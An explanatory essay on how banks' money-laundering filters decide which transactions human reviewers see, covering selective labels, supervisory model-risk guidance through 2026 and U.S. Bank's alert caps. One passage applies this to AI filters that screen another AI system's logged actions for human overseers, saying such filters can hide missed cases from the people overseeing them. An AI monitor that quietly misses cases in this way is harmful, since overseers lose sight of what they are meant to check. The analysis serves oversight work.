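# When AI decides which cases reach human reviewers: lessons from bank model risk governance

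## How a bank filter decides what people see

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations require banks to watch for it and report what they find to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A large bank handles far more payments than its staff could read, so it relies on transaction monitoring software, which screens transactions for signs of crime and flags some for possible human review. Each flagged item is called an alert. Investigators work mostly from alerts, so the software largely determines which customers bank staff ever look at.

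In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 members of the institute, an advocacy group for large US banks, reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2017. That is roughly one report for every 25 alerts, though several alerts can feed one report. All US filers together submitted 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, according to *Where Dirty Money Stops*, the law firm OlarteMoure's digest of FinCEN's annual review. Nobody has a comparable count of the suspicious transactions that raised no alert.

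### The duty to report

The rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations), covers transactions of at least $5,000, singly or combined. A bank must file a SAR, even without proof of a crime, when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that someone is hiding its origin, or that someone has arranged the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements. It must also file if a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

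The bank has 30 calendar days to file a SAR from the day it first detects the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. Federal bank supervisors coordinate through a council, the FFIEC, whose manual for examiners covers SARs in the chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. According to that chapter, the 30 days begin once someone has carried out an appropriate review and judged the transaction suspicious, not when the system raises an alert. On that reading, the filing period never begins for a transaction that nobody reviews, although the bank must still run an adequate monitoring system. The FFIEC also accepts that no bank can detect everything, and it tells examiners to concentrate on the bank's process rather than on individual filing decisions.

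The $5,000 floor may rise. A 2025 Senate bill would double it (Senator Kennedy's office, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said his department is also considering higher reporting thresholds (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

### One customer's deposits, step by step

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,400 in cash, then makes three more cash deposits of the same size over the next ten days. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people try to avoid that report by splitting their cash into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. The owner may be structuring her deposits, or she may just run a busy restaurant.

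Her deposits first have to reach the monitoring software, which takes its data from the bank's core processing system. The software then applies rules, computes a score, or does both. A crude rule flags only cash above $10,000 in a single day, so it misses all four deposits. The FFIEC gives a nearly identical filter as an example of one a bank may need to refine. A better rule flags repeated deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, or adds up smaller sums over a couple of weeks.

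More adaptive systems compare a customer with their own past or with similar customers. A customer's past can be misleading, though. For example, a check-cashing business ought to withdraw large amounts of cash to pay its clients, but one that has always deposited cash instead will look normal if the software compares it only with its own history. If the system produces a score, the bank sets a threshold, which is the score or amount an item must reach before the software passes it on.

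If the restaurant owner's deposits raise an alert, the alert joins a queue. Many banks add a triage layer here, a rule or model that decides which alerts people review and which it closes or leaves unseen. An investigator who gets the alert checks the account history, the bank's file on the customer and outside sources such as press reports, then writes a recommendation. One person or a committee then decides whether to file a SAR or close the matter. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that it has filed one.

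### False alarms and missed cases

The filter can flag an honest restaurant owner, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a money launderer, which is a missed case (a false negative).

False alarms are common and expensive. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) reports that over 98% of money-laundering alarms can be false. Banks spend 21.41 hours of staff time on each SAR they file, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98, according to industry survey data in SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, a summary of a letter from trade associations. The survey comes from the side that wants the burden reduced, but part of the gap may come from what FinCEN counted. Sidley's *FinCEN looks to financial industry for comment on burden imposed* (2020), a law firm's note on an earlier FinCEN notice, lists six stages in producing a SAR and explains that FinCEN had estimated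 the cost of only three. FinCEN had left out the filter and the work it creates, which includes running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and turning alerts into cases.

Whatever the true figure, a manager can see this cost. Investigators complain about it, and it turns up in the budget.

When the filter misses a laundering case, nothing happens at the bank that day. No one opens a file, and usually no one outside complains, because laundering has no direct victim. Card theft is different, because the customer will call the bank. Some missed laundering cases surface later, when a grand jury subpoena arrives or an employee notices something odd. But this information comes from outside the filter, and only for the cases that somebody happened to find.

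Banks would object that they are already too afraid of missing things. In the *Testimony of John Court* (2026), the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel told a House subcommittee that penalties for inadvertent omissions push banks to file large numbers of low-value reports. That is plausible, and it is consistent with missed cases going unnoticed. Fear of a penalty most affects decisions about alerts that are already open, because not filing could later look bad. It gives investigators no reason to search transactions that the software never showed them.

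### Outcomes exist only where someone looked

The difference in visibility also distorts the data a bank might use to test or improve its filter. A bank learns whether a transaction deserved a report only if somebody reviews it. This is the selective-labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting it while advising a microlender that had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. He could check the software where it would have refused applicants the officers approved, but he had no repayment data where it would have lent to applicants they refused. A closely related problem in medicine is verification bias. If only the patients whom doctors select get the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong.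 *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on this bias from 1983.

A bank has outcomes only for the transactions that its old filter sent to human reviewers, so a new model trained on those outcomes gets better at finding the kinds of transactions the old filter already found.

The outcomes are also only proxies for whether a crime occurred. Banks rarely hear what became of their SARs, as *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) points out, so the label records only that staff reported something. *AMLgentex* (2025) adds that investigators who see many false alarms may report some transactions out of caution, and may also close a real case by mistake.

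In an invented example, a bank handles 100,000 transfers in a month, of which 100 deserve a report. Its rule raises 50 alerts. The investigators, who never make mistakes in this example, report 40 and close 10. Four in five alerts are good, a higher share than most compliance departments achieve, but the rule misses 60 cases that deserve a report. The filter's recall, the share of deserving cases it catches, is 40%, and the bank cannot tell this from its files.

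The bank now tests two replacement models on the same month of transfers, and counts every transfer that nobody reviewed as harmless. Model A, which was trained on the old alerts, sends 42 transfers to reviewers, including all 40 known cases. Model B, which uses other patterns, sends 35 of the known cases and 45 transfers that the old rule had not flagged, for a total of 80. Of those 45, 30 should be reported and 15 are in fact harmless.

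| Filter | Alerts | Good alerts, on the bank's records | Recall, on the bank's records | Good alerts, in truth | Recall, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 50 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Model A | 42 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Model B | 80 | 44% | 88% | 81% | 65% |

Based on its own records, the bank would buy Model A and reject Model B, even though Model B catches 25 more cases than either of the others. Overall accuracy doesn't help the bank choose, because a filter that sent nothing to reviewers would still classify 99.9% of the transfers correctly.

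D'Amour explains a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that puts a size on this ignorance. They worked with decisions such as bail, but the logic carries over to alerts. Count a missed case as an error of cost 1 and a false alarm as an error of cost ℓ. The bank's data then fix the difference in total error between the old filter and an untried one only to within a range of width

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(the old filter left the item alone and the new one would pass it on).

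To compare the two filters, the bank only needs to learn the outcomes of items that the new filter would pass on and the old one did not. Items on which the filters agree don't affect the comparison, because both filters make the same errors on them, and the bank already has outcomes for items that only the old filter passed on. Each remaining item is either a catch, which adds 1 to the new filter's score, or a false alarm, which subtracts ℓ. For Model B there are 45 such items. If investigators read them, the bank would know which filter is better. It would still not know the recall of either, because the comparison leaves out the 30 cases that both filters miss. To find those, people have to review a sample of what neither filter passed on.

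The pattern also appears in published tests on synthetic data, where the experimenters know which transactions are laundering. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) includes a test on 1.43 million transactions in which one model raised 72 alerts. Of these, 64 were correct, but the model missed 1,633 laundering transactions, a recall of under 4%. A set of simple rules caught 525, or about 31%, but raised some 150,000 alerts. An investigator would much prefer to work from the model's alerts, but could not tell from them that the rules caught about eight times as many laundering transactions.

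Labels also tend to be missing for the criminals who are hardest to catch. In the simulation behind *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and the more evasive schemes receive one at about half the rate of the standard ones. Ranking models on such labels favors models that are good at catching less careful criminals. The 14.5% is the designers' assumption, not a measurement of real banks, but real launderers who take more care seem unlikely to be confirmed more often.

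Better statistics can only partly repair this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard adjustments for a skewed sample often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision makers knew. If the old rule never sent reviewers a transfer below some amount, reweighting the larger transfers won't show what the small ones contain.

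Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) worked with DNB, Norway's largest bank, on *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*. They found that a model can do worse if its training data leaves out uninvestigated transactions or alerts that staff closed without a report. Their own model used both and did better than the bank's existing approach. Its training data covered more kinds of transactions, but a laundering transaction that nobody investigated would still be labelled as normal.

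Three US supervisory agencies acknowledged in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) that banks may lack information about real outcomes. They also noted that a bank may choose to accept more alerts to catch more.

### Four places where a bank can lose a case

The 60 missed cases in the example all failed to meet a rule's criteria. In a real bank, a case can drop out at four points, and each leaves the bank with different evidence to examine afterwards.

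A transaction may never enter the filter. If the data feed leaves out a payment type or a group of customers, the affected transactions get no score. This lowers coverage, the share of activity that enters the filter. Testing the thresholds will not reveal the gap, because the missing transactions never reach the system being tested. To find them, someone has to compare the bank's payment records with what the monitoring software received.

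A transaction that does enter may score too low, as the restaurant owner's deposits did under the crude rule. But the bank at least has the record, and often a score, so it can find transactions just below the threshold and have people review them.

An alert cap is a fixed limit on how many alerts the filter passes on, whatever their scores. When the queue is full, the cap drops items that meet the bank's own standard for suspicion. The FFIEC expects a bank to assign staff according to its risks and transaction volume. A bank that uses a cap instead fits the apparent amount of suspicious activity to the staff it has.

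Finally, an investigator or a triage layer may close an alert that should have led to a report. This error usually leaves the best record, since the alert exists and someone may have written down why they closed it. Such explanations may be becoming less common. The examiners' manual still says banks should record their reasons for not filing, but it now refers readers to guidance from October 2025. Court told Congress, with approval, that under this guidance banks do not have to document a decision not to file. If software closed the alert, there may be no human reasoning to record.

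The losses at each stage compound. Suppose 80% of a bank's real cases enter the filter, 70% of those reach the threshold, 90% of those fit under the cap, and investigators judge 90% of those correctly. The bank then reports about 45% of its real cases. A team that tested only the threshold would estimate 70%.

All of this applies to AI systems that choose cases for human oversight, whether the cases are bank alerts, medical images or the logged actions of another AI system. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tests language models that sort alerts into "monitor" and "escalate", and measures recall for the escalated ones. Because the test begins with alerts, it cannot count a transaction that never raised one, and a better model at that step would not recover it. A model that learns from earlier reviewers' decisions is also limited by which cases those reviewers saw. Human overseers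 would have difficulty noticing these problems because most of what they know about the traffic comes through the filter. As with Model A, they might agree with 95% of what it sends them while its recall is 40%.

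## What supervisors ask of these models, 2011 to 2026

The main US guidance on bank models has described how a bank should check its models and who should do so, but it has never set a recall that a filter must reach. From April 2011 to April 2026 the central document was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The letter covered bank models of every kind, including those that value securities or estimate how much capital a bank needs. The agencies took ten years to explain how it applied to money-laundering filters.

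### Models and the people who challenge them

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and OCC guidance attached to SR 11-7, defines a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. One part of a model takes in data and assumptions, another does the calculations, and a third reports the result in a form the business can use. Expert judgment may supply the inputs as long as the output is a number. A score for how suspicious a customer's deposits look fits this definition easily, but a rule that flags any cash deposit above $10,000 fits less well because it doesn't estimate anything.

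Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The agencies stressed misuse because a sound model can still cause harm in a setting its designers did not anticipate. For example, a filter tuned on cash deposits at branches might work as designed but be of little use for a bank's new payment app.

The agencies' main safeguard was effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to force changes. The 2011 text divides this into incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are better when the reviewers did not build the model and their pay rewards critical work. Competence means technical skill plus familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence means that someone acts on the findings. The agencies suggested looking for evidence of influence in past cases where a validation led the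 bank to change a model or the way it used one. An outsider can apply that test. If a validation team has reviewed a filter for six years and no threshold has changed as a result, either the thresholds needed no change or the bank did not act on the findings.

The agencies were wary of relying on a model's own users for criticism. Users tend to object to results that hurt them and accept favorable ones, and they may decide that a model carries little risk because its decisions look good for the institution. The users of a money-laundering filter are investigators and compliance managers, who know its output best. They will complain if it sends them too many cases, but they have little reason to object when it misses some, because their queue is shorter and the department costs less.

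### The three parts of validation

Validation assesses whether a model works as intended and what its limits are. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), lists three elements of validation: evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

Reviewers evaluate conceptual soundness by examining a model's design and the evidence for it. Suppose the restaurant owner's bank adopts the rule that flags repeated deposits between $7,000 and $10,000. A reviewer would ask why the range starts at $7,000, whether the data behind that choice came from customers like this bank's, and how the number of alerts would change if the floor dropped to $6,500. The 2011 text calls this last check sensitivity analysis. If a small change in input causes a large change in output, the model may be unstable.

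Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes into use. One component is process verification. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and complete and that nobody has altered the code without approval. Of everything in the 2011 guidance, this check is the most likely to reveal that a payment type never reaches the filter. Another component is benchmarking, in which the bank compares the model with other data or with other models, such as a challenger model. When the two disagree, the bank has to find out why, since the benchmark may be wrong. The agencies also warned that agreement can be falsely reassuring. Two models trained on the same old alerts, for instance, would tend to agree because they miss the same cases.

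Banks were also supposed to analyze overrides, which are cases where a user ignores, alters or reverses the model's output. A high override rate suggests that the model needs revision. With a bank's transaction filter, almost all of this evidence concerns false alarms. An investigator can close an alert that the software raised, but can't override the result for a transaction it didn't flag, because that transaction never appears in the queue. Even a bank that tracked overrides faithfully would therefore learn very little about missed cases.

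Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what actually happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank checks forecasts against a period it did not use to build the model. Federal Reserve and OCC staff illustrated it with value-at-risk, a forecast of how much a trading desk might lose. Every trading day ends with an actual profit or loss, so the bank can count how often its losses exceeded the forecast. The bank has no such result for a transfer that nobody reviewed, so in the invented example, an outcomes analysis based on the bank's records would have found no cases that the old rule missed.

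The 2011 guidance made some provision for missing data. If a bank could not perform a necessary validation, it was to document this, tell users and senior management, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. For a money-laundering filter, that would mean telling the bank's executives in writing that nobody knows what share of suspicious transactions the software finds. A bank can find some of the missing outcomes through below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of items the filter did not pass on.

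Under the guidance, banks were also to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the deficiencies were fixed.

### How the guidance came to cover money-laundering filters

In April 2021 the three agencies issued SR 21-8, their statement on models that support Bank Secrecy Act compliance. Banks had been asking whether transaction monitoring systems were models, and the agencies left that decision to each bank. They thought a stand-alone tool that flags transactions on a single factor, such as wire transfers above a certain value, was probably not a model. But whether a bank called its system a model, a tool or an application, it had to manage the risks in line with safety and soundness principles.

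The supervisors' most useful statement for catching missed cases covers automated monitoring systems in general, including rules as well as models. According to the Federal Reserve and its partners, prudent risk management involves periodically reviewing and testing the filtering criteria and thresholds. It also involves independently validating the system's methodology and effectiveness to make sure it detects potentially suspicious activity.

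The agencies gave no interval, sample size or method. In a footnote, they tied the frequency to the bank's risk profile and to changes in it, such as new products, new types of customer or a merger. They also wrote that the 2011 guidance was "not meant to serve as a set of testing procedures." A bank could therefore sample what its thresholds left out, or check that the existing alerts were of good quality, and call either one periodic testing. Only the sampling would have found any of the 60 missed cases in the invented example.

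Much of the statement was meant to reassure banks. The agencies repeated that the guidance did not have the force of law, and they did not expect banks to run duplicate tests for model risk and for money-laundering compliance. They also wanted banks to be able to adapt quickly as criminals changed their methods, so a bank could set a policy that let it make less significant changes to a model without revalidating it.

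That flexibility is sensible up to a point, because a bank that had to fully validate every adjustment would leave outdated thresholds in place for longer. But a bank could also raise its thresholds in ten small steps, none of them material under its own policy, and end up with far fewer alerts without anyone having reviewed the total effect. The agencies left banks to decide which changes need full validation.

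### What changed on April 17, 2026

The agencies replaced both letters with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its examiners' booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, as its *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

The new text is much narrower in scope than the 2011 version, but its content is mostly familiar. Effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring also remain, and banks should still validate the models they buy from vendors.

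| | Under the 2011 and 2021 letters | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Simple rules | Often not models, but prudent banks test their thresholds periodically | Outside the guidance if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them |
| Generative and agentic AI | No separate treatment | Outside the guidance |
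| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model and its use |
| Legal force | None | None, and departing from the guidance brings no supervisory criticism |

The guidance may also be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion line if it uses unusually many or unusually complex models, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. The agencies expect other smaller banks to rely on internal practices suited to their size. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

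The change in definition matters more for transaction monitoring. A model is now a "complex" quantitative method, and the agencies exclude deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A deterministic rule always gives the same answer for the same input. Many first-stage monitoring filters work this way, including the rule that missed the restaurant owner's deposits. It's less clear whether the exclusion applies when a bank uses statistics to choose a rule's threshold, for example by setting it at the 99th percentile of similar customers' deposits. That rule arguably has a statistical theory behind its design and is still a model. If so, a bank that guesses its thresholds has less guidance to follow than one that uses statistics to set them.

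The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI models. If a bank used a fixed rule to raise alerts, a conventional machine-learning model to rank them and a language model to close the ones that look harmless, the guidance would cover only the ranking. For the other two steps, the agencies refer the bank to its own risk management and governance practices.

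The new text also weakens the guidance in smaller ways. Its passage on ongoing monitoring omits overrides and the regular check that incoming data are complete, although data quality still appears under model testing. The 2021 sentence about testing filtering criteria and thresholds has no counterpart in the passages on validation and monitoring. The 2011 text defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences, which the new text narrows to adverse financial consequences. Missing a money launderer costs a bank money only if the authorities find out, so a strict reader might conclude that a weak filter carries little model risk. The agencies partly address this by noting that models built to help meet regulatory requirements generally carry greater risk than others.

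### Criticism, and the footnote that remains

In the sentence that drew the most attention, the agencies wrote that because the guidance sets no enforceable standards, "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." Supervisory criticism includes findings that examiners raise with a bank and expect it to fix. In a footnote, the agencies added that they may still take supervisory action over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

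Legally, this was hardly new, since SR 11-7 was never binding either and the footnote cites the agencies' existing regulations on guidance. But the law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes the statement as a deliberate departure, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law.

Before 2026, an examiner who found that a bank had not tested its monitoring thresholds for five years could point to the annual review in SR 11-7 and the periodic testing in SR 21-8, and in practice the bank would probably have agreed to fix the problem. Now the examiner has to argue that the neglect was unsafe or unsound, or that it broke the law. Federal regulations still require every bank to have a reasonably designed program for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, but "reasonably designed" is a much vaguer standard than "at least annually," and a failure to meet it is easier to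 prove after a scandal.

The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had left out. Some supervisors have since begun to address those kinds. The OCC (2026) has issued a framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence" and of agents built on it. The framework covers extending model risk management, keeping humans in the loop, testing, and independent challenge, and it includes a method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The uses it lists include fraud detection, payments and risk management.

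In September 2026, the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, also published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Later that month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

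### New York wrote its expectations into law

New York's Department of Financial Services had taken a different approach ten years earlier. Its investigations had found shortcomings in banks' monitoring programs, which it blamed on weak governance and accountability at senior levels. It responded with Part 504 of its regulations, a binding rule that took effect in January 2017. WilmerHale's client note *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) says federal law had never set out a monitoring program in such detail.

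Part 504 applies to banks with a New York charter, check cashers, money transmitters and the New York branches of foreign banks. It does not cover federally chartered banks. WilmerHale expected the rule to have a wider effect because large institutions often run one monitoring system across the group.

The codified text, which Justia reproduces, requires a covered institution to test its monitoring program from end to end before and after it goes live. The institution must document its detection scenarios and the assumptions, parameters and thresholds behind them, and keep assessing whether they are still relevant. It must identify every source of relevant data and make sure that complete data reach the software. It must also have written procedures for investigating alerts and deciding which ones lead to a report. These duties apply to the extent they are relevant to the institution. They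 cover three of the four places where a bank can lose a case: entry to the filter, the threshold and the investigation.

The fourth is the alert cap, which the New York Department of Financial Services originally meant to address too. A sentence in its 2015 proposal would have barred institutions from changing a program to avoid or minimize suspicious activity reports, or because they lacked the resources to review the number of alerts the program generated. A marked-up copy of *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, which compares the proposal with the final rule, shows that the department deleted this sentence.

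WilmerHale explains that, from the industry's point of view, the ban would have prevented institutions from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false positives. That's a fair objection. A bank whose staff spend their days clearing alerts on honest check-cashing businesses has good reason to change the rule that generates them, and the overloaded queue may be how it discovered the problem. The department could have allowed such changes on condition that the bank first tested what it would miss. Instead, it replaced the ban with a documentation requirement. An institution that has identified areas needing material improvement must document them and its plans to fix them, and keep those documents available for inspection.

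The final rule still limits how far a bank can match its alerts to its staff. The bank must fund the program adequately, employ or hire qualified people to review the alerts, and set thresholds designed to detect potential money laundering. A bank that raised a threshold only because it was short of reviewers would struggle to show that it had met these duties. But without a direct prohibition to cite, the department would have to argue from these general requirements. Federal authorities did not need such a prohibition to penalize U.S. Bank in 2018 for capping alerts to fit its staff.

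The department also softened other parts of the proposal. The proposal called for "easily understandable" documentation of thresholds, but the final text requires only documentation. The final text also omits the proposal's mention of periodic testing, though it keeps the tests before and after launch and the ongoing analysis of thresholds.

Part 504's most distinctive requirement is a personal certification. By April 15 each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that they have taken all steps necessary to confirm that the program complies, and that to the best of their knowledge it does. The institution must keep the supporting records for five years. The proposed rule had placed the duty to certify on the chief compliance officer alone and mentioned criminal penalties for a false certification. The department removed that mention but can still refer cases to the state attorney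 general.

Certification makes it harder for senior people to claim that they knew nothing about the filter, but it may also discourage some of them from looking for its flaws. WilmerHale noted that the rule does not explain what an institution should do if it knows of a material deficiency when the deadline arrives. If a compliance officer has a sample of unflagged transactions reviewed in March and the reviewers find a dozen missed cases, signing in April becomes awkward. The rule doesn't mention such reviews, and an officer who never ordered one avoids this problem unless the department decides that "all steps necessary" included it.

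### FinCEN's proposal, and credit for using AI

FinCEN enforces the Bank Secrecy Act but did not join in any of the guidance on model risk. In April 2026, a week before the banking agencies replaced that guidance, FinCEN published its own plan to rewrite the rules for anti-money-laundering programs. FinCEN (2026) proposes to consider separately whether a bank has properly established its program and whether it carries the program out in all material respects. If the program is properly established, FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action unless the bank had a significant or systemic failure to carry it out.

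Federal bank supervisors acting on FinCEN's behalf would have to observe the same limit. Except in urgent cases, they would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before taking a significant supervisory action. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the director would weigh several factors when deciding whether an action was justified, including whether the bank uses "innovative tools such as artificial intelligence that demonstrate the effectiveness" of its program.

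To earn this credit, a bank would have to show that its AI system is effective, but the fact sheet includes no measure of missed cases. Like the FFIEC, FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect everything, and it would define an effective program as one that the bank has established and maintained according to the rule. Model A from the invented example could therefore look impressive, although Model B would deserve the credit more.

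FinCEN also wants to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their own subjective judgment for a bank's reasonable decisions about risk. Banks would still be required to have their programs tested by people who are truly independent and who focus on effectiveness. But choosing a threshold is mostly a matter of judgment, and effective challenge depends on someone being able to contest that choice. Under this standard, an auditor should still be able to contest a threshold using a sample of missed cases, which is objective evidence, but might not be able to do so merely because the threshold looked too high.

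The rule is not final. The comment period closed on June 9, according to the accounting firm BDO. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit union regulator had made matching proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, still described these as proposed rules on October 26.

### What happens to a bank that finds its own missed cases

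A bank that tests a better filter may discover that the old one has been missing cases for years. If that discovery could lead to a penalty, the bank has a reason not to test new filters.

The banking agencies and FinCEN issued the *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* in December 2018. It says that if a bank tests an AI-based monitoring system and finds suspicious activity that its existing process would have missed, the agencies will not automatically assume that the existing process is deficient. It also says that a pilot that exposes gaps in a compliance program will not necessarily lead to supervisory action.

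The words "automatically" and "necessarily" leave the agencies considerable discretion. In such cases they would assess the existing process independently of the pilot's results, so they could still find it inadequate on other evidence. FinCEN's 2026 proposal builds on the joint statement by assuring institutions that experiment responsibly with new technology that they will not face additional enforcement risk "solely" because they used it. This assurance doesn't excuse any failings the experiment uncovers, and institutions must still report suspicious transactions as usual.

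The bank's response to what it finds probably matters most. FinCEN warns against "paper programs" that meet the rule's technical requirements without achieving anything. In its example, a bank's testing reveals that a new type of customer is high risk, but the bank keeps treating those customers as low risk. FinCEN would not consider that program reasonably designed. Examiners would also ask whether a bank has failed to address a lack of resources that it knows, or should know, may be keeping it from carrying out its program. A bank that found missed cases, filed the late reports and fixed the threshold would be in a fairly good position under this approach, but if it did nothing about the missed cases, its test results would be strong evidence against it.

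A bank could avoid both outcomes by never running the test. "Should know" is meant to catch some of this, but it's hard to prove what a bank should have known about transactions nobody has looked at. The assurances would be more persuasive if they distinguished between a bank that discovered its own failures and one that waited for the police to find them. The 2018 statement begins to make this distinction but doesn't specify how much leniency a bank can expect.

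### The argument over burden

Banks complain that they spend too much time on alerts and reports of little value, as Court told Congress. They also complain that validating the systems that produce them takes too much effort. When the agencies asked in 2021 how well the model guidance suited anti-money-laundering compliance, some respondents worried that examiners would expect banks to apply the guidance in full.

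The supervisors first answered that the guidance was flexible. In SR 21-8 they had already told banks that the guidance required no particular framework or duplicate work. By 2026 they had moved much closer to the banks' position. FinCEN shares the concern that the models, which banks designed for different types of risk, may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted to address illicit finance risks." In a one-page summary of its proposal, FinCEN (2026) promises to shift compliance away from a "check-the-box" exercise so that banks can focus resources on higher-risk areas.

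"Ill-fitted" is partly right. Outcomes analysis depends on learning what happened, and for most transactions the bank never does. That calls for different tests, such as sampling what the filter leaves out, but it doesn't justify testing money-laundering filters less than a model whose errors show up in the next morning's trading results.

Others think that supervision is already too weak. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, warning that the policies could hamper oversight of AI-related risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). In December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards on money laundering, and two other international bodies concluded that the United States is falling short in combating it (Appel, 2026,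 *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*). That conclusion makes it harder to argue that the main problem with American monitoring is too much caution, although it doesn't show that any particular bank's filter is missing too much.

The two complaints also conflict. To reduce worthless alerts, a bank has to raise a threshold or retire a rule, which is safe only if it has checked what it would miss. If people review 500 transactions from the band it plans to stop flagging and find nothing suspicious, the bank can defend the change to an examiner. If they find 20 cases that deserve a report, the bank knows the alerts were worth reviewing. Without this test, it has to either keep paying for the reviews or cut the alerts without knowing what it will miss.

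## U.S. Bank: alerts capped to fit the staff

From at least 2007 until 2012, investigators at U.S. Bank reviewed samples of the activity that its filter left out. They kept finding customers whom the bank should have reported, and the bank eventually stopped the tests. Its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, admitted this in 2018 when it accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as part of a settlement. U.S. Bank was then the fifth largest bank in the country, with over 3,100 branches and mostly domestic, retail business.

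### How the caps worked

In April 2004 the bank began monitoring its transactions with SearchSpace, commercial software from a University College London spin-out. Finextra's *Searchspace raises $5.5m from Scottish Equity Partners* lists Barclays, UBS and Wells Fargo among the company's clients, so the choice was not unusual.

Part of the software, called Security Blanket, looked for unusual customer behavior. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), it scored events on each account every month, added up the scores and raised alerts on the accounts or customers with the highest totals. If the restaurant owner from the earlier example normally deposited $2,000 a week, four deposits of $9,400 would raise her score. From 2005 the bank also ran queries, rules that searched the data for particular signs of suspicious activity. It had 22 of them.

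On the vendor's recommendation, the bank fixed the number of alerts that Security Blanket would raise each month instead of the score that would trigger one. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank itself had grown. In internal memoranda, it usually justified the cuts on the grounds that queries were more likely to find suspicious activity and investigators should spend their time on those. But the bank also capped the six queries that typically produced the most alerts, which makes this reason less convincing. The minutes of the meetings on queries give no reason for those caps.

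For several wire transfer queries, staff chose which alerts to investigate through a process they called triage. In June 2013 these queries flagged over 57,000 customers, some of whom the bank may have counted twice, and staff reviewed fewer than 100 of them. The bank had no written procedure for this triage until its regulator, the OCC, asked about it in April 2014.

Another setting, the 90-day rule, stopped queries from raising a new alert on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days. Some rule of this kind makes sense to avoid opening the same case every week, but U.S. Bank's version applied however suspicious the new activity was, even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. It therefore shielded customers the bank already had some reason to watch. Suppose an investigator looked into the restaurant owner's deposits on March 1 and reported her. If she began wiring large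 sums abroad three weeks later, no query could flag her account until the end of May.

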